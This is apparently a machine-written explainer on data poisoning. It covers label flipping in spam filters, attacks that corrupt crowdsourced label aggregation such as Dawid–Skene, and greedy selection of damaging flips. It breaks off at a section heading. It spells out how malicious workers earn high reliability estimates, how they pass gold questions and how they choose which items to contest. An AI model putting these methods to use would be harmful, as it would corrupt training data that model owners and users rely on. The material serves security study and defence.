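# Label flipping in crowdsourced training data, and how attackers predict the labels of points they inject

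## What is an attack through training labels, and who decides the labels?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on labelled examples, written as pairs (x, y). Here x is an input, such as an email, an image or a program file, and y is its correct label, such as "spam", "cat" or "malicious". With enough pairs, the model can learn to predict y for an x that nobody has labelled. An attack through training labels exploits the model's dependence on those labels. Some attackers supply wrong labels, which is called label flipping. Others add their own examples and leave the labelling to the victim, after predicting which labels the victim will assign.

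NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and spam filtering is still the easiest setting for understanding how these attacks work.

### Six emails

Suppose a spam filter has only six emails to learn from. Three are spam and three are "ham", the usual name for legitimate mail.

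| Email | Text | Honest label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap watches, buy now | spam |
| 2 | free prize, claim now | spam |
| 3 | cheap pills, free delivery | spam |
| 4 | meeting moved to Tuesday | ham |
| 5 | invoice for the June order | ham |
| 6 | invoice attached, see you at the meeting | ham |

SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, chose to attack, starts from a simple score for each word. Let s be the share of spam emails that contain the word and h the share of ham emails that do. The score is s / (s + h), so a word seen only in ham gets 0 and a word seen only in spam gets 1. (SpamBayes then adjusts the scores of rare words and combines the most telling ones into a score for the whole message. The toy example can do without both steps.)

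"Invoice" occurs in no spam and in two of the three ham emails, so its score is 0. "Attached" also scores 0. Suppose someone labels email 6 as spam without changing the text of any email. The filter now has four spam and two ham emails. "Invoice" occurs in a quarter of the spam and half of the ham, so its score rises to 1/3. The score of "attached" rises from 0 to 1, because the only email containing it now counts as spam.

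Models that do not count words are vulnerable to the same attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes training as commonly a search for the model f that minimises the sum of a loss ℓ(y, f(x)) over all training pairs, plus a penalty for complexity. The loss measures how badly the prediction f(x) disagrees with the label y. If y is wrong, the loss on that pair is lowest when the prediction matches the wrong label, so training pushes the model towards that label. How far the model moves depends on how many other pairs push it in the opposite direction.

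Relabelling email 6 is a label flip because its training label now differs from the one an honest labeller would give. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An injected point is a sample that the attacker inserts into the data the victim will label and train on. Suppose a spammer sends a seventh email, "cheap watches, invoice attached, meeting", and the recipient correctly marks it as spam. "Invoice" now occurs in a quarter of the spam and two thirds of the ham, so its score is 3/11, or about 0.27. The injected email does most of the damage to this word's score that the flip did, even though every label is honest.

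The poisoned share is the fraction of the training set that the attacker has added or relabelled. In the toy example, it is one sixth for the flip and one seventh for the injected email. For injected points, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write it as n_p / (n_tr + n_p), where n_p is the number of poisoned points and n_tr the number of clean ones. Shares as large as those in the toy example are more realistic than they may look, since *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 survey, puts the usual limit somewhere under 30% of the data. Barreno and colleagues remark that it is difficult to see how a learner could learn anything useful if all the data were poisoned, so the interesting question is how small a share an attacker needs.

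### Who assigns the labels

The labelling process is whatever assigns labels to unlabelled examples, and it varies a good deal between systems.

Images are usually labeled by paid crowds. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million pictures, got its labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous people do small tasks for small fees. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point out that the quality of these workers varies and their labels are noisy, so a colluding group can easily label maliciously without anyone noticing. Requesters often ask several workers about each item and merge the answers, so a single malicious worker may have no effect, but an attacker can bring in more. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) treats injecting malicious workers as more realistic than tampering with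 normal workers' answers.

Ordinary users also label data, usually by pressing a button. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes a typical email spam detector, which periodically updates itself on new messages that users have labelled. The public can also supply the example along with the label. The dataset behind *SpamDam* (2024), a system for detecting spam text messages, contains 76,577 spam messages that people reported on social networks from 60,941 different accounts. An attacker may be able to influence the labels of only one class. Anyone with an account can report a harmless message as spam, but corrupting the benign messages is much harder, because they come from end users and an attacker would have to control a large portion of those users.

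Experts and software do most of the labelling in computer security. The engineers who train a malware detector may decide themselves whether a file is malicious, or they may use the verdict of an antivirus service such as VirusTotal. Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a teacher model labels the examples used to train a student model, so the labels come from whoever supplies the teacher.

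All of these labellers make honest mistakes, which researchers call label noise. Noise can be random or follow a pattern, as when workers keep confusing two similar classes. An attacker instead chooses errors for their effect on the model. A careless worker might mislabel email 1 as easily as 5 or 6, but someone who wants invoices blocked would choose 5 or 6.

### Three attackers

An attacker's options depend on two powers, and an attacker may have only one of them. The first, label control, is the power to set or change the labels of some training examples. The second is the power to add examples to the training data.

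| Attacker | Sets labels? | Supplies examples? | Typical position | What the attacker has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | yes | no | malicious crowd worker; supplier of a teacher model | which labels to change |
| Examples only | no | yes | spammer; malware author; owner of a website that data collectors copy | which label others will give |
| Both | yes | yes | user who uploads and tags an item; participant in shared training | what to add, and under which label |

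*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a labels-only attack as a game. The victim collects clean data with labels +1 and −1, the attacker flips some of the labels, and the victim trains a model on the result. The attacker wins if the model gives one chosen new input the label the attacker wanted. The attacker doesn't change the inputs, so the victim has no strange-looking examples to spot, a practical advantage that Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues mention in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). But a careful person who rechecks the labels can see that the flipped ones are wrong.

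An attacker with both powers is the strongest of the three. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model together and each user has complete control over the data and labels on their own device. In a cruder case outside the laboratory, described by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to poison Google's image search. The most general setting that *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers lets the attacker replace up to n training points with anything. Flipping n labels is a special case of this, so a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against one who can only flip the same number of labels.

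Published taxonomies make a similar three-way division but tend to define the middle case differently. For example, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label attacks, input attacks and data attacks, and its input attacker perturbs training samples while preserving their original labels. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this is awkward because an attacker would normally have to breach the defender's database to change data the defender already holds. An attacker can add data without a breach if the defender collects data from outside, for instance by scraping the public internet.

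The examples-only attacker is often the most realistic, mainly because many organisations let strangers contribute examples but do the labelling themselves. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes a malware author who can get a file into a detector's training set, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious or benign. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a retailer who can contribute to an organisation's spam dataset by emailing its staff. Large datasets are vulnerable too. *SAGE* (2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale dataset, by buying expired domains that the dataset indexes.

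This access is easy to get, but the attacker has to predict someone else's decision. The seventh email, "cheap watches, invoice attached, meeting", shows why. If the recipient marks it as spam, the score of "invoice" rises and the filter becomes more likely to block real invoices. If the recipient leaves it as ham, "invoice" stays at 0 while "cheap" falls from 1 to 8/11, or about 0.73, so the filter becomes more likely to let spam through. That second outcome helps an attacker who wants to get advertisements through, but not one who wants to block invoices. Because the same example does opposite kinds of damage under the two labels, the attacker needs label prediction, the ability to predict which label others will give an injected example.

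Attackers can sometimes predict the label easily. In one attack on email filters described in the 2022 survey, the attacker uses a blacklisted address to send messages that resemble legitimate email. The address almost guarantees that the messages will be labeled "spam", and the filter then trains on their innocent words as examples of spam.

A clean-label attack, in the sense most useful here, is one in which every injected point carries the label an honest expert would give it. NIST uses the phrase for any poisoning in which the attacker does not control the labels, and calls this "a realistic threat model". The two senses usually coincide, but they differ when the labeller errs. If an attacker correctly predicts that an antivirus service will label a malicious file as benign, the attack is clean-label only in NIST's sense, because the attacker did not control the label but the label is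 false.

### Sorting attacks by what they aim at

Attacks can be classified by who controls what. Another classification, which almost everyone in the field uses or adapts, has three axes. It comes from Barreno and colleagues, who published a preliminary version in 2006.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training data and so changes the model, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished model already gets wrong. Label flips and injected points are causative. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack produces false negatives, which let something harmful past the filter, and an availability attack usually produces false positives, which block something legitimate. The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack aims at a particular input, and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of inputs. The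 combinations give eight classes, though each axis is really a spectrum.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Send harmless mail built from the words of one planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets that spam in | Do the same for a campaign with many variants, any of which will serve |
| Causative, availability | Send spam that contains the likely wording of a rival's bid, so that the filter blocks the bid | Send spam full of everyday words, so that the filter blocks normal mail |
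| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam until it passes | Disguise many different spams and use whichever passes |
| Exploratory, availability | Send out spam with one victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies bury that inbox | Do the same to any of several inboxes in an organisation |

The causative integrity attack is the least obvious of these. In the paper's example, the planned spam reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which has a different meaning but looks the same to a filter that considers words one at a time. Once the filter has trained on this harmless version as ham, it is more likely to pass the sales pitch. The main difficulty is timing, since the filter must retrain before the campaign starts. A word as strongly associated with spam as "Viagra" would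 also be harder to make acceptable this way. The attack needs the label "ham", while both causative availability attacks in the table need "spam", so an attacker who controls no labels has to predict a different one for each type of attack.

Cinà and colleagues later extended the scheme. They add privacy violations as a third kind of harm, and distinguish attackers who want one specific wrong answer from those who will accept any. They also treat backdoor attacks as a separate category, in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

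The meaning of "availability" has changed. Barreno and colleagues (2010) treated whether an attack is against availability or integrity as a separate question from whether it is targeted or indiscriminate. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues equate availability attacks with indiscriminate ones and integrity attacks with targeted ones, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also reserves "availability" for attacks that reduce a model's overall usefulness. If a contractor poisons a spam filter so that it blocks a single competing bid, that is a targeted availability attack in the 2010 scheme and an integrity attack in the newer usage.

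## How can a few dishonest workers change a label that many people vote on?

When requesters ask several workers to label the same item, they combine the answers by some rule, which is called aggregation. The number of workers who label each item is the redundancy. Aggregation handles honest mistakes well, because people who err independently rarely outvote those who are right. It is less effective against malicious workers, the accounts that an attacker owns, hires or directs, because the attacker can have several of them mislabel the same item.

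### Getting into the crowd

The simplest way for an attacker to join a paid crowd is to sign up as a worker. Platforms let requesters screen workers by their record, but a good record is weak evidence of good work. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, hired only Mechanical Turk workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Several of the most prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed pattern. Agreement between annotators in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, below the researchers' expectation of about 0.80. After the researchers removed these workers' answers and had the posts labelled again, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908.

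According to the study, these workers had kept their high ratings because many requesters are afraid to reject bad work, since workers can retaliate on sites that review requesters. The study calls the workers malicious, but they seem to have wanted quick money rather than wrong labels. Someone who did want wrong labels could have passed the same screening.

An attacker who needs many votes needs many accounts, and there is a market for them. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in accounts at Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI, whose customers have included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Posing as a Spanish resident, they met a man with a Kenyan phone number who offered to open an account in their name. He planned to connect through a household internet address in Spain to make the account look local. He said he obtained ten such accounts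 a day. Another man told them that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

I would discount those numbers somewhat, since they come from people advertising a fraudulent service. The reporters paid $100 for an account and got nothing. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts, but it didn't directly answer whether the person who signs up is the person who does the work. The motive throughout was wages, which are higher for accounts registered in rich countries. AlgorithmWatch describes nobody using the accounts to corrupt labels, but one person with 40 working accounts would have 40 votes.

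Bad work can also go unpunished for a long time. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and in many cases still got paid, according to internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained and the technology news site Futurism reported on.

Feedback buttons are even easier to exploit, because nobody hires or screens the people who press them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers both wrote and labelled the emails, and they wanted the filter to learn to let their later mail through.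 Bursztein gives no figure for how much the filter changed.

People use rating and reporting buttons to get legitimate content blocked or ranked lower. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to bring down the score of CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google's reporting tools against a competitor.

### What a majority vote can absorb

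Suppose each item has two possible labels and five workers vote on it. Honest workers are right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and malicious workers always give the wrong answer. The merged label is wrong whenever at least three votes are wrong.

| Votes on the item | Chance that the merged label is wrong |
|---|---|
| Five honest | 5.8% |
| Four honest, one malicious | 18.1% |
| Three honest, two malicious | 48.8% |
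| Two honest, three malicious | 100% |
| Each vote has a one-in-five chance of being malicious | 25.1% |

The first figure is the chance that three, four or five honest workers mislabel the same item. With two malicious votes, one honest mistake makes the majority label wrong, and the chance that at least one of three honest workers errs is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. In the last row, a vote is wrong if it's malicious (0.2) or if it's honest and mistaken (0.8 × 0.2), for a total of 0.36. The label is wrong more often in that row than with exactly one malicious vote per item, because some items get two or three malicious votes by chance.

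An attacker who can choose which items to vote on can change more labels by concentrating votes on fewer items. Suppose 1,000 items get five votes each, and the attacker casts 1,000 of the 5,000 votes. Without an attack, about 58 merged labels would be wrong. One malicious vote on every item raises that to about 181, two votes on each of 500 items to about 273, and three votes on each of 333 items to about 372. An attacker who cares about only one item needs just three of the 5,000 votes.

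Collecting more votes per item helps only if a small enough share of them is malicious. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a 2016 proof that, under certain conditions, the error of the merged labels falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows. In the example here, an average vote must be more likely right than wrong. If m is the malicious share of votes, a vote is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − m), which is above one half only when m is below 37.5%. With 20% of votes malicious, going from five votes per item to 21 cuts the error from 25.1% to 9.3%. With 40% malicious, adding votes in the same proportions makes the labels worse.

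Collecting more votes per item helps more against an attacker who targets a single item. With 21 votes, two malicious ones raise the chance of a wrong label only from about 0.1% to 0.7%. But 21 votes cost the requester more than four times as much as five, which is presumably why many real datasets have three, five or ten votes per item.

### Weighing workers by their record

Majority voting gives every worker's answer the same weight, however bad their previous answers were. The best-known alternative is a model that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It jointly estimates each worker's reliability and the true labels, using only the workers' answers.

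For labels 0 and 1, the Dawid–Skene model gives each worker k two numbers. The first, α, is the probability that the worker answers 1 when the true label is 1, and the second, β, is the probability of answering 0 when the true label is 0. A further number, p, is the share of items whose true label is 1. Nobody knows any of these in advance, so the computation goes back and forth:

1. Start from provisional labels, for instance the majority vote on each item.
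2. Estimate the workers from the labels. A worker's α is the share of the items provisionally labelled 1 on which that worker answered 1, and β is the same for 0.
3. Estimate the labels from the workers. For each item, compute ω, the probability that the true label is 1, using Bayes' rule: ω = A / (A + B). Here A is p times the probability of getting exactly these answers if the label is 1, and B is (1 − p) times their probability if the label is 0.
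4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item in proportion to ω, until the numbers stop changing. Items with ω above 0.5 get the label 1.

Step 3 is simpler when both labels are equally common and a worker is equally reliable on both. If that reliability is a, each of the worker's answers multiplies the odds of the chosen label by a / (1 − a). A worker who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4. A worker who guesses has a reliability of 0.5, so their answers leave the odds unchanged.

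For example, four honest workers might each have an estimated reliability of 0.8, while a malicious fifth contradicts them so consistently that the estimate for that worker is 0.1. Two honest workers label a spam email "spam", the other two label it "ham", and the malicious worker also votes "ham". Majority voting would choose "ham". In the Dawid–Skene model, the four honest answers cancel out, and the malicious answer multiplies the odds of "ham" by 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 that the email is spam. The model treats the malicious worker's answers as evidence for the opposite label, which goes further than the usual description of such workers as losing their weight.

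In simulations, Dawid–Skene also works against crude attackers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two adversaries. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. I think the results with three votes per item are more telling. Replacing the adversaries with two more mediocre annotators raised majority voting's accuracy by about four points, from 81.2% to 85.4%, but raised Dawid–Skene's by only half a point, from 88.2% to 88.7%.

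*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) corrupted the answers of up to half the annotators on an existing dataset and compared Dawid–Skene with item response models, which come from educational testing. Dawid–Skene generally did better when few annotators were corrupted and worse when many were. On tasks with more than two classes, though, corrupted annotators answered at random, which is about the mildest form of attack.

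The model also assumes that workers err independently once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of aggregation methods, identifies colluding adversaries as especially damaging because they break this assumption. For example, suppose three honest workers label ten items, each getting a different pair wrong, and two colluders get all ten wrong. On six of the items, one honest mistake joins the two colluders' votes and the majority is wrong. Each honest worker then agrees with the majority labels on six items out of ten, and so does each colluder, so their agreement scores can't be used to tell them apart.

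### Earning influence with correct answers

Using that many colluders is expensive, so a subtler attacker can have a few malicious workers answer correctly most of the time to earn high reliability estimates. In the spam example, suppose the fifth worker has agreed with the others on the easy emails and has an estimated reliability of 0.9. The four honest answers still cancel out, but the fifth worker's vote multiplies the odds of "ham" by 9, and the spam email gets the label "ham" with probability 0.9. This worker could even overturn a two-to-one honest majority, since the honest side's net odds would be only 4 to 1.

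A successful flip also improves the malicious workers' scores. The model scores workers against its own merged labels, so when the attacker flips a label, the model marks the malicious workers correct and the honest workers who gave the right label wrong.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the malicious workers' answers to maximise

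(number of merged labels that change) + λ × (sum of α + β over the malicious workers).

The first part represents the damage, the second represents the disguise, and λ sets the balance between them. The two parts overlap, because a worker with a high reliability estimate is harder to spot and also has more weight on the items worth attacking. On items where the honest workers nearly all agree, a wrong answer would not change the label and would lower the worker's reliability estimate, so the best choice is to agree with them.

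The best malicious answers are hard to find because changing any of them alters every estimate in the model. Miao and colleagues alternate between two steps. They run Dawid–Skene on all the answers, honest and malicious, to get the current labels and reliabilities, then adjust the malicious answers in the direction that raises the objective. A yes-or-no answer can't be adjusted slightly, so during the search they treat each malicious answer as a probability between 0 and 1 and replace the count of changed labels with a smooth curve. At the end they round each malicious answer to 0 or 1.

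They tested the attack by adding malicious workers to three sets of answers from real people. Each malicious worker labelled as many items as the average honest worker did, and the items were selected at random.

| Task | Items | Honest workers | Honest answers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the smile in this photo genuine? | 2,134 | 64 | about 8 |
| Do two descriptions refer to the same product? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 |
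| Is this tweet positive about a company? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 |

In the smile data, malicious workers making up 27% of the crowd changed nearly half of the merged labels. Workers who answered at random, or who always contradicted the merged label, had very little effect. Two malicious workers who gave 250 answers each changed more than 10% of the labels, or over 200. Some of those items may have had no malicious answers, because the attack also changes the estimated reliability of honest workers, and so how much their votes count on other items.

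The tweets were much more resistant. The same 27% changed about 2% of the labels or fewer. Malicious workers supplied the same share of the answers on both tasks, so their share can't explain the gap. Twenty honest answers per tweet must have helped, but redundancy can't be the only reason, because the product task had only three answers per item and still suffered less than the smiles. I suspect that how often honest people disagree also matters. Genuine and posed smiles are hard to tell apart, and when honest workers are split on an item, a few dishonest votes can change its label.

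Two features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it might be in practice. The experiment counts every label that changed, and on a task as noisy as the smiles some of those changes may have corrected a mistake. More importantly, the attacker could see every honest answer before choosing the malicious ones. Miao and colleagues call this a worst case and suggest that an attacker could eavesdrop on the traffic between the workers and the platform. They also tried an attacker who sees the honest answers on only some of the items, from 30% upwards, with 3% of workers malicious. The attack still beat the crude alternatives, but its advantage shrank as the attacker saw fewer of the answers.

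### Choosing which items to contest

Workers on many platforms can pick their own tasks, and an attacker seldom knows which aggregation rule the requester uses. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that accounts for both.

Being able to choose which items to label helps the attacker. The best targets are items on which honest workers are almost evenly split, because one or two extra votes can reverse the result and a wrong answer attracts little suspicion when many honest workers gave it too. The attacker can submit only a fixed number of answers, and uses an optimisation procedure to choose which items to answer and what answers to give. As in the 2018 attack, the procedure's objective increases when merged labels change and decreases when malicious workers stand out.

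Most aggregation rules add up weighted votes for each label and choose the label with the largest total. In majority voting, every weight is 1. In weighted majority voting, each worker has a single weight. Dawid–Skene uses the logarithms of each worker's estimated probabilities as weights, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds. An attacker who does not know which rule is in use computes the best answers against one rule of this kind and hopes that they also work against the real one.

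Chen and colleagues tried four substitutes against eight target rules on four datasets. Dawid–Skene and ZenCrowd, a simplified relative of it, worked best. The table below gives the average success rates for attacks computed on those two. An attack succeeds on an item when it changes the merged label from right to wrong. The table also gives results from a separate test in which the attacker saw the honest answers on only 30% of the items.

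| Task | Honest answers per item | Success, all honest answers visible | Success, 30% of items visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two events in a text | 10 | 26.25% | 1.84% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 41.06% | 1.39% |
| Sentiment towards a company | 20 | 11.08% | 0.16% |
| Same product or not? | 3 | 55.34% | 0.30% |

In the tests that produced these high figures, only 2.8% to 6.2% of the workers were malicious, or five per dataset, but each of them labelled half of all the items. That added an average of 2.5 malicious answers per item. On the product task, honest workers had given only three answers per item, so five people out of 181 supplied about 45% of all the answers. A requester who counts workers rather than answers would miss this. Capping the number of items per worker would make the attack much harder, because the attacker would need more workers to supply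 the same number of answers.

The last column shows that the attack nearly failed. A rate of 1.84% on the event-order task means at most eight or nine wrong labels out of 462, and 0.16% on the sentiment task means one or two out of 1,000. The attacker's restricted view is not the only possible reason for the drop. In this test, the malicious workers also labelled 30% of the items rather than half, the product task had one malicious worker instead of five, and the attack targeted only weighted majority voting. The attack was still on average 5.7 times as successful as the one from 2018 under the same restrictions. I think these numbers are closer than the full-view ones to what an outsider could expect from a handful of accounts.

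Chen and colleagues also checked how the malicious workers would do on gold questions, whose right answers the requester already knows. Malicious workers scored higher than honest ones on only two of the four datasets, although the paper claims that they look even better than normal workers on average. They averaged 0.869 against 0.795 for honest workers on the sentiment task, and 0.905 against 0.786 on the product task. They did worse on the other two, with 0.754 against 0.840 on the order of events and 0.741 against 0.835 on the sentence task, but even scores of around 0.75 might pass a lenient test.

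Workers following the 2018 method scored far below honest ones on the same gold questions, even though Miao and colleagues reported high reliability for them. Both results can hold because Dawid–Skene reliability measures agreement with the merged labels, some of which the attack has already changed, whereas the attacker can't change the true answers used to score gold questions.

### Numbers instead of categories

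Some platforms ask workers for numbers, such as a temperature or a rating, and average the answers. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* describes an attack on such averages, including a rule called CRH that gives more weight to workers whose numbers lie close to the current average. The malicious workers push chosen items as far as they can while staying within the range of honest answers, so that none of their numbers is an obvious outlier. On items where they have little to gain, they agree with the crowd to increase their weight on the others. In one dataset, 38 people rated the emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% of workers malicious, or about four accounts, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, which means a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. The attacker in this test again saw every honest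 answer. A second version of the attack uses only a sample of them, and does more damage when the sample is larger.

An attacker might also learn from the results that a platform publishes. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes DeepPois, an attack on systems that collect measurements from many people's devices. The attacker knows only what its own devices record and what the platform announces after each round. It submits false data and uses the announced result to adjust its strategy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward rose over successive rounds and exceeded that of two simpler attacks. The attacker doesn't need to see everyone's answers, but it does need many rounds to practise in. It couldn't learn this way if a requester labelled a dataset only once and kept the merged labels private.

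### Crowds that mix people and language models

Miao et al. and Chen et al. used answers from datasets published between 2008 and 2017, before workers could consult chatbots. Today, several workers may submit the same chatbot's answer, so requesters can't be sure that five accounts represent five separate judgements.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that such submissions make up a small, heavily clustered part of the total, and that requesters routinely approve them. A classifier flagged 73 AI-assisted submissions as coming from tasks that explicitly banned AI. The researchers checked all 73 by hand and confirmed the ban for 61. Online studies aren't quite the same as labelling jobs, but they draw on similar workers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which asked people to label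 posts about well-being, told annotators not to use AI, blocked known browser-based agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text, but it acknowledges that no protocol can fully rule out AI use.

Other requesters use the models deliberately. In *CrowdAgent* (2025), software agents run the whole labelling process, with roles modelled on those in a human crowd. The system secretly mixes items with known answers into the data to measure the quality of the annotators' work.

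Copies of one model make the same mistakes, whether or not the requester invited them, so their use removes much of the benefit of asking several workers. Five independent people who are each right 90% of the time produce a wrong majority on 0.9% of items. If three of the five paste in answers from the same model, which is also right 90% of the time, the model's answer is always the majority and the error rate is 10%. A method such as Dawid–Skene may make things worse, because it will rate accounts that always agree with one another and with the merged label as the most reliable workers.

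Workers who copy answers from a model make an attacker's job easier, even if they aren't attackers themselves. If two out of five workers copy from the same model, every item the model gets wrong already has two wrong votes, and one malicious vote completes the majority. The attacker can find those items without seeing anyone else's votes, by asking the same model the questions and checking which ones it gets wrong.

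## Which labels does an attacker flip, and how much damage follows?

The damage from label flipping depends a great deal on which labels the attacker picks, so the number of wrong labels that survive aggregation is a poor guide to the harm. In one experiment, randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In another, flipping one label in 200 made a model miss nearly every truck sound.

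Research on choosing which labels to flip goes back to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), in which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov looked for the flips that would most harm a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can. A year later, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert stated the problem formally. Each flip has a cost or risk for the attacker, and the total must stay within a budget.

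### The attacker's problem

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use a simpler form in which every flip costs the same. The training set has m examples, each labelled +1 or −1, and the attacker may flip p of the labels. The attacker also holds n validation examples, which resemble the data the model will meet in use. The task is to

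choose the p flips that maximise (1/n) × (sum of ℓ(y, f(x)) over the validation examples),

where f is the model that the victim gets by minimising the loss on the flipped training set.

Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level optimisation. The attacker looks for the flips that maximise the model's loss on honest data, given that the victim will train the model to minimise its loss on data containing the flipped labels. To find out how much damage one set of flips does, the attacker has to train a model on the data with those flips.

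An attacker can't test every possible set of flips because there are far too many. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the 20 most damaging flips among 300 training examples by exhaustive search, which meant checking more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Researchers can answer a narrower question exactly, namely how few flips would change the model's answer on one particular input. Until recently, the exact method for neural networks could handle only a few hundred training points. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) gives a polynomial-time method, which makes standard image datasets manageable. The method applies to infinitely wide networks, a theoretical limit in which training has a simple mathematical form. An attacker who wants to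 raise the overall error of an ordinary network still has to approximate.

### One flip at a time

Paudice and colleagues approximate with a greedy search, which always takes the best next step and never reconsiders:

1. Take each label that is still honest, flip it, train a model, measure the validation loss and flip the label back.
2. Keep the flip that produced the highest loss.
3. Repeat until p labels are flipped.

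With 100 training examples and 20 flips, the search trains 1,810 models instead of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ that an exhaustive search would need. It still scales badly, since choosing 1,000 flips among 50,000 images would take almost 50 million training runs.

Paudice and colleagues expect an aggressive attacker to flip the labels of points far from the decision boundary, which is where the model's prediction changes from one class to the other. A small example shows why. Suppose ten emails are scored by how much they look like spam. Five legitimate ("ham") emails score −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and five spam emails score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ham is labeled −1 and spam +1, and the filter fits a straight line f(x) = wx + b to these labels by least squares. It classifies an email as spam when f(x) is positive, so the boundary is at −b/w.

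Because the positions are symmetric around zero, b is the average label, and w is the sum of each position times its label, divided by the sum of the squared positions. With honest labels, b = 0 and w = 30/110, so the boundary is at 0.

Now the attacker relabels some spam as ham. Each flip lowers b by 0.2, and a flip at position x also lowers the numerator of w by 2x, which is 2 for the email at 1 and 10 for the email at 5. Flipping the email at 5 therefore flattens the line much more, and a flatter line has to go further to reach zero.

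| Spam relabelled as ham | w | b | Boundary | Emails misclassified, by their honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at 1 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| at 5 | 0.18 | −0.2 | 1.10 | 1 |
| at 1 and 2 | 0.22 | −0.4 | 1.83 | 1 |
| at 4 and 5 | 0.11 | −0.4 | 3.67 | 3 |

The advantage of far flips depends on the loss, though. Paudice and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which support vector machines also use and which is zero for any point well on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose the filter uses this loss with almost no penalty for complexity. A single flip at 1 then moves the boundary to 1.5 and lets one spam email through, while a single flip at 5 moves it only to 0.5 and lets none through. With two flips, the far ones do more damage. Flipping 1 and 2 lets those two emails through, but flipping 4 and 5 makes the filter label everything ham,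 so all five spam emails get through.

A greedy attacker choosing among the spam emails would flip the email at 1 first and never find the pair at 4 and 5. Xiao and colleagues similarly object to choosing flips based only on the current classifier, because every flip changes the classifier and the attacker therefore has to judge flips in combination.

### Near, far and random flips

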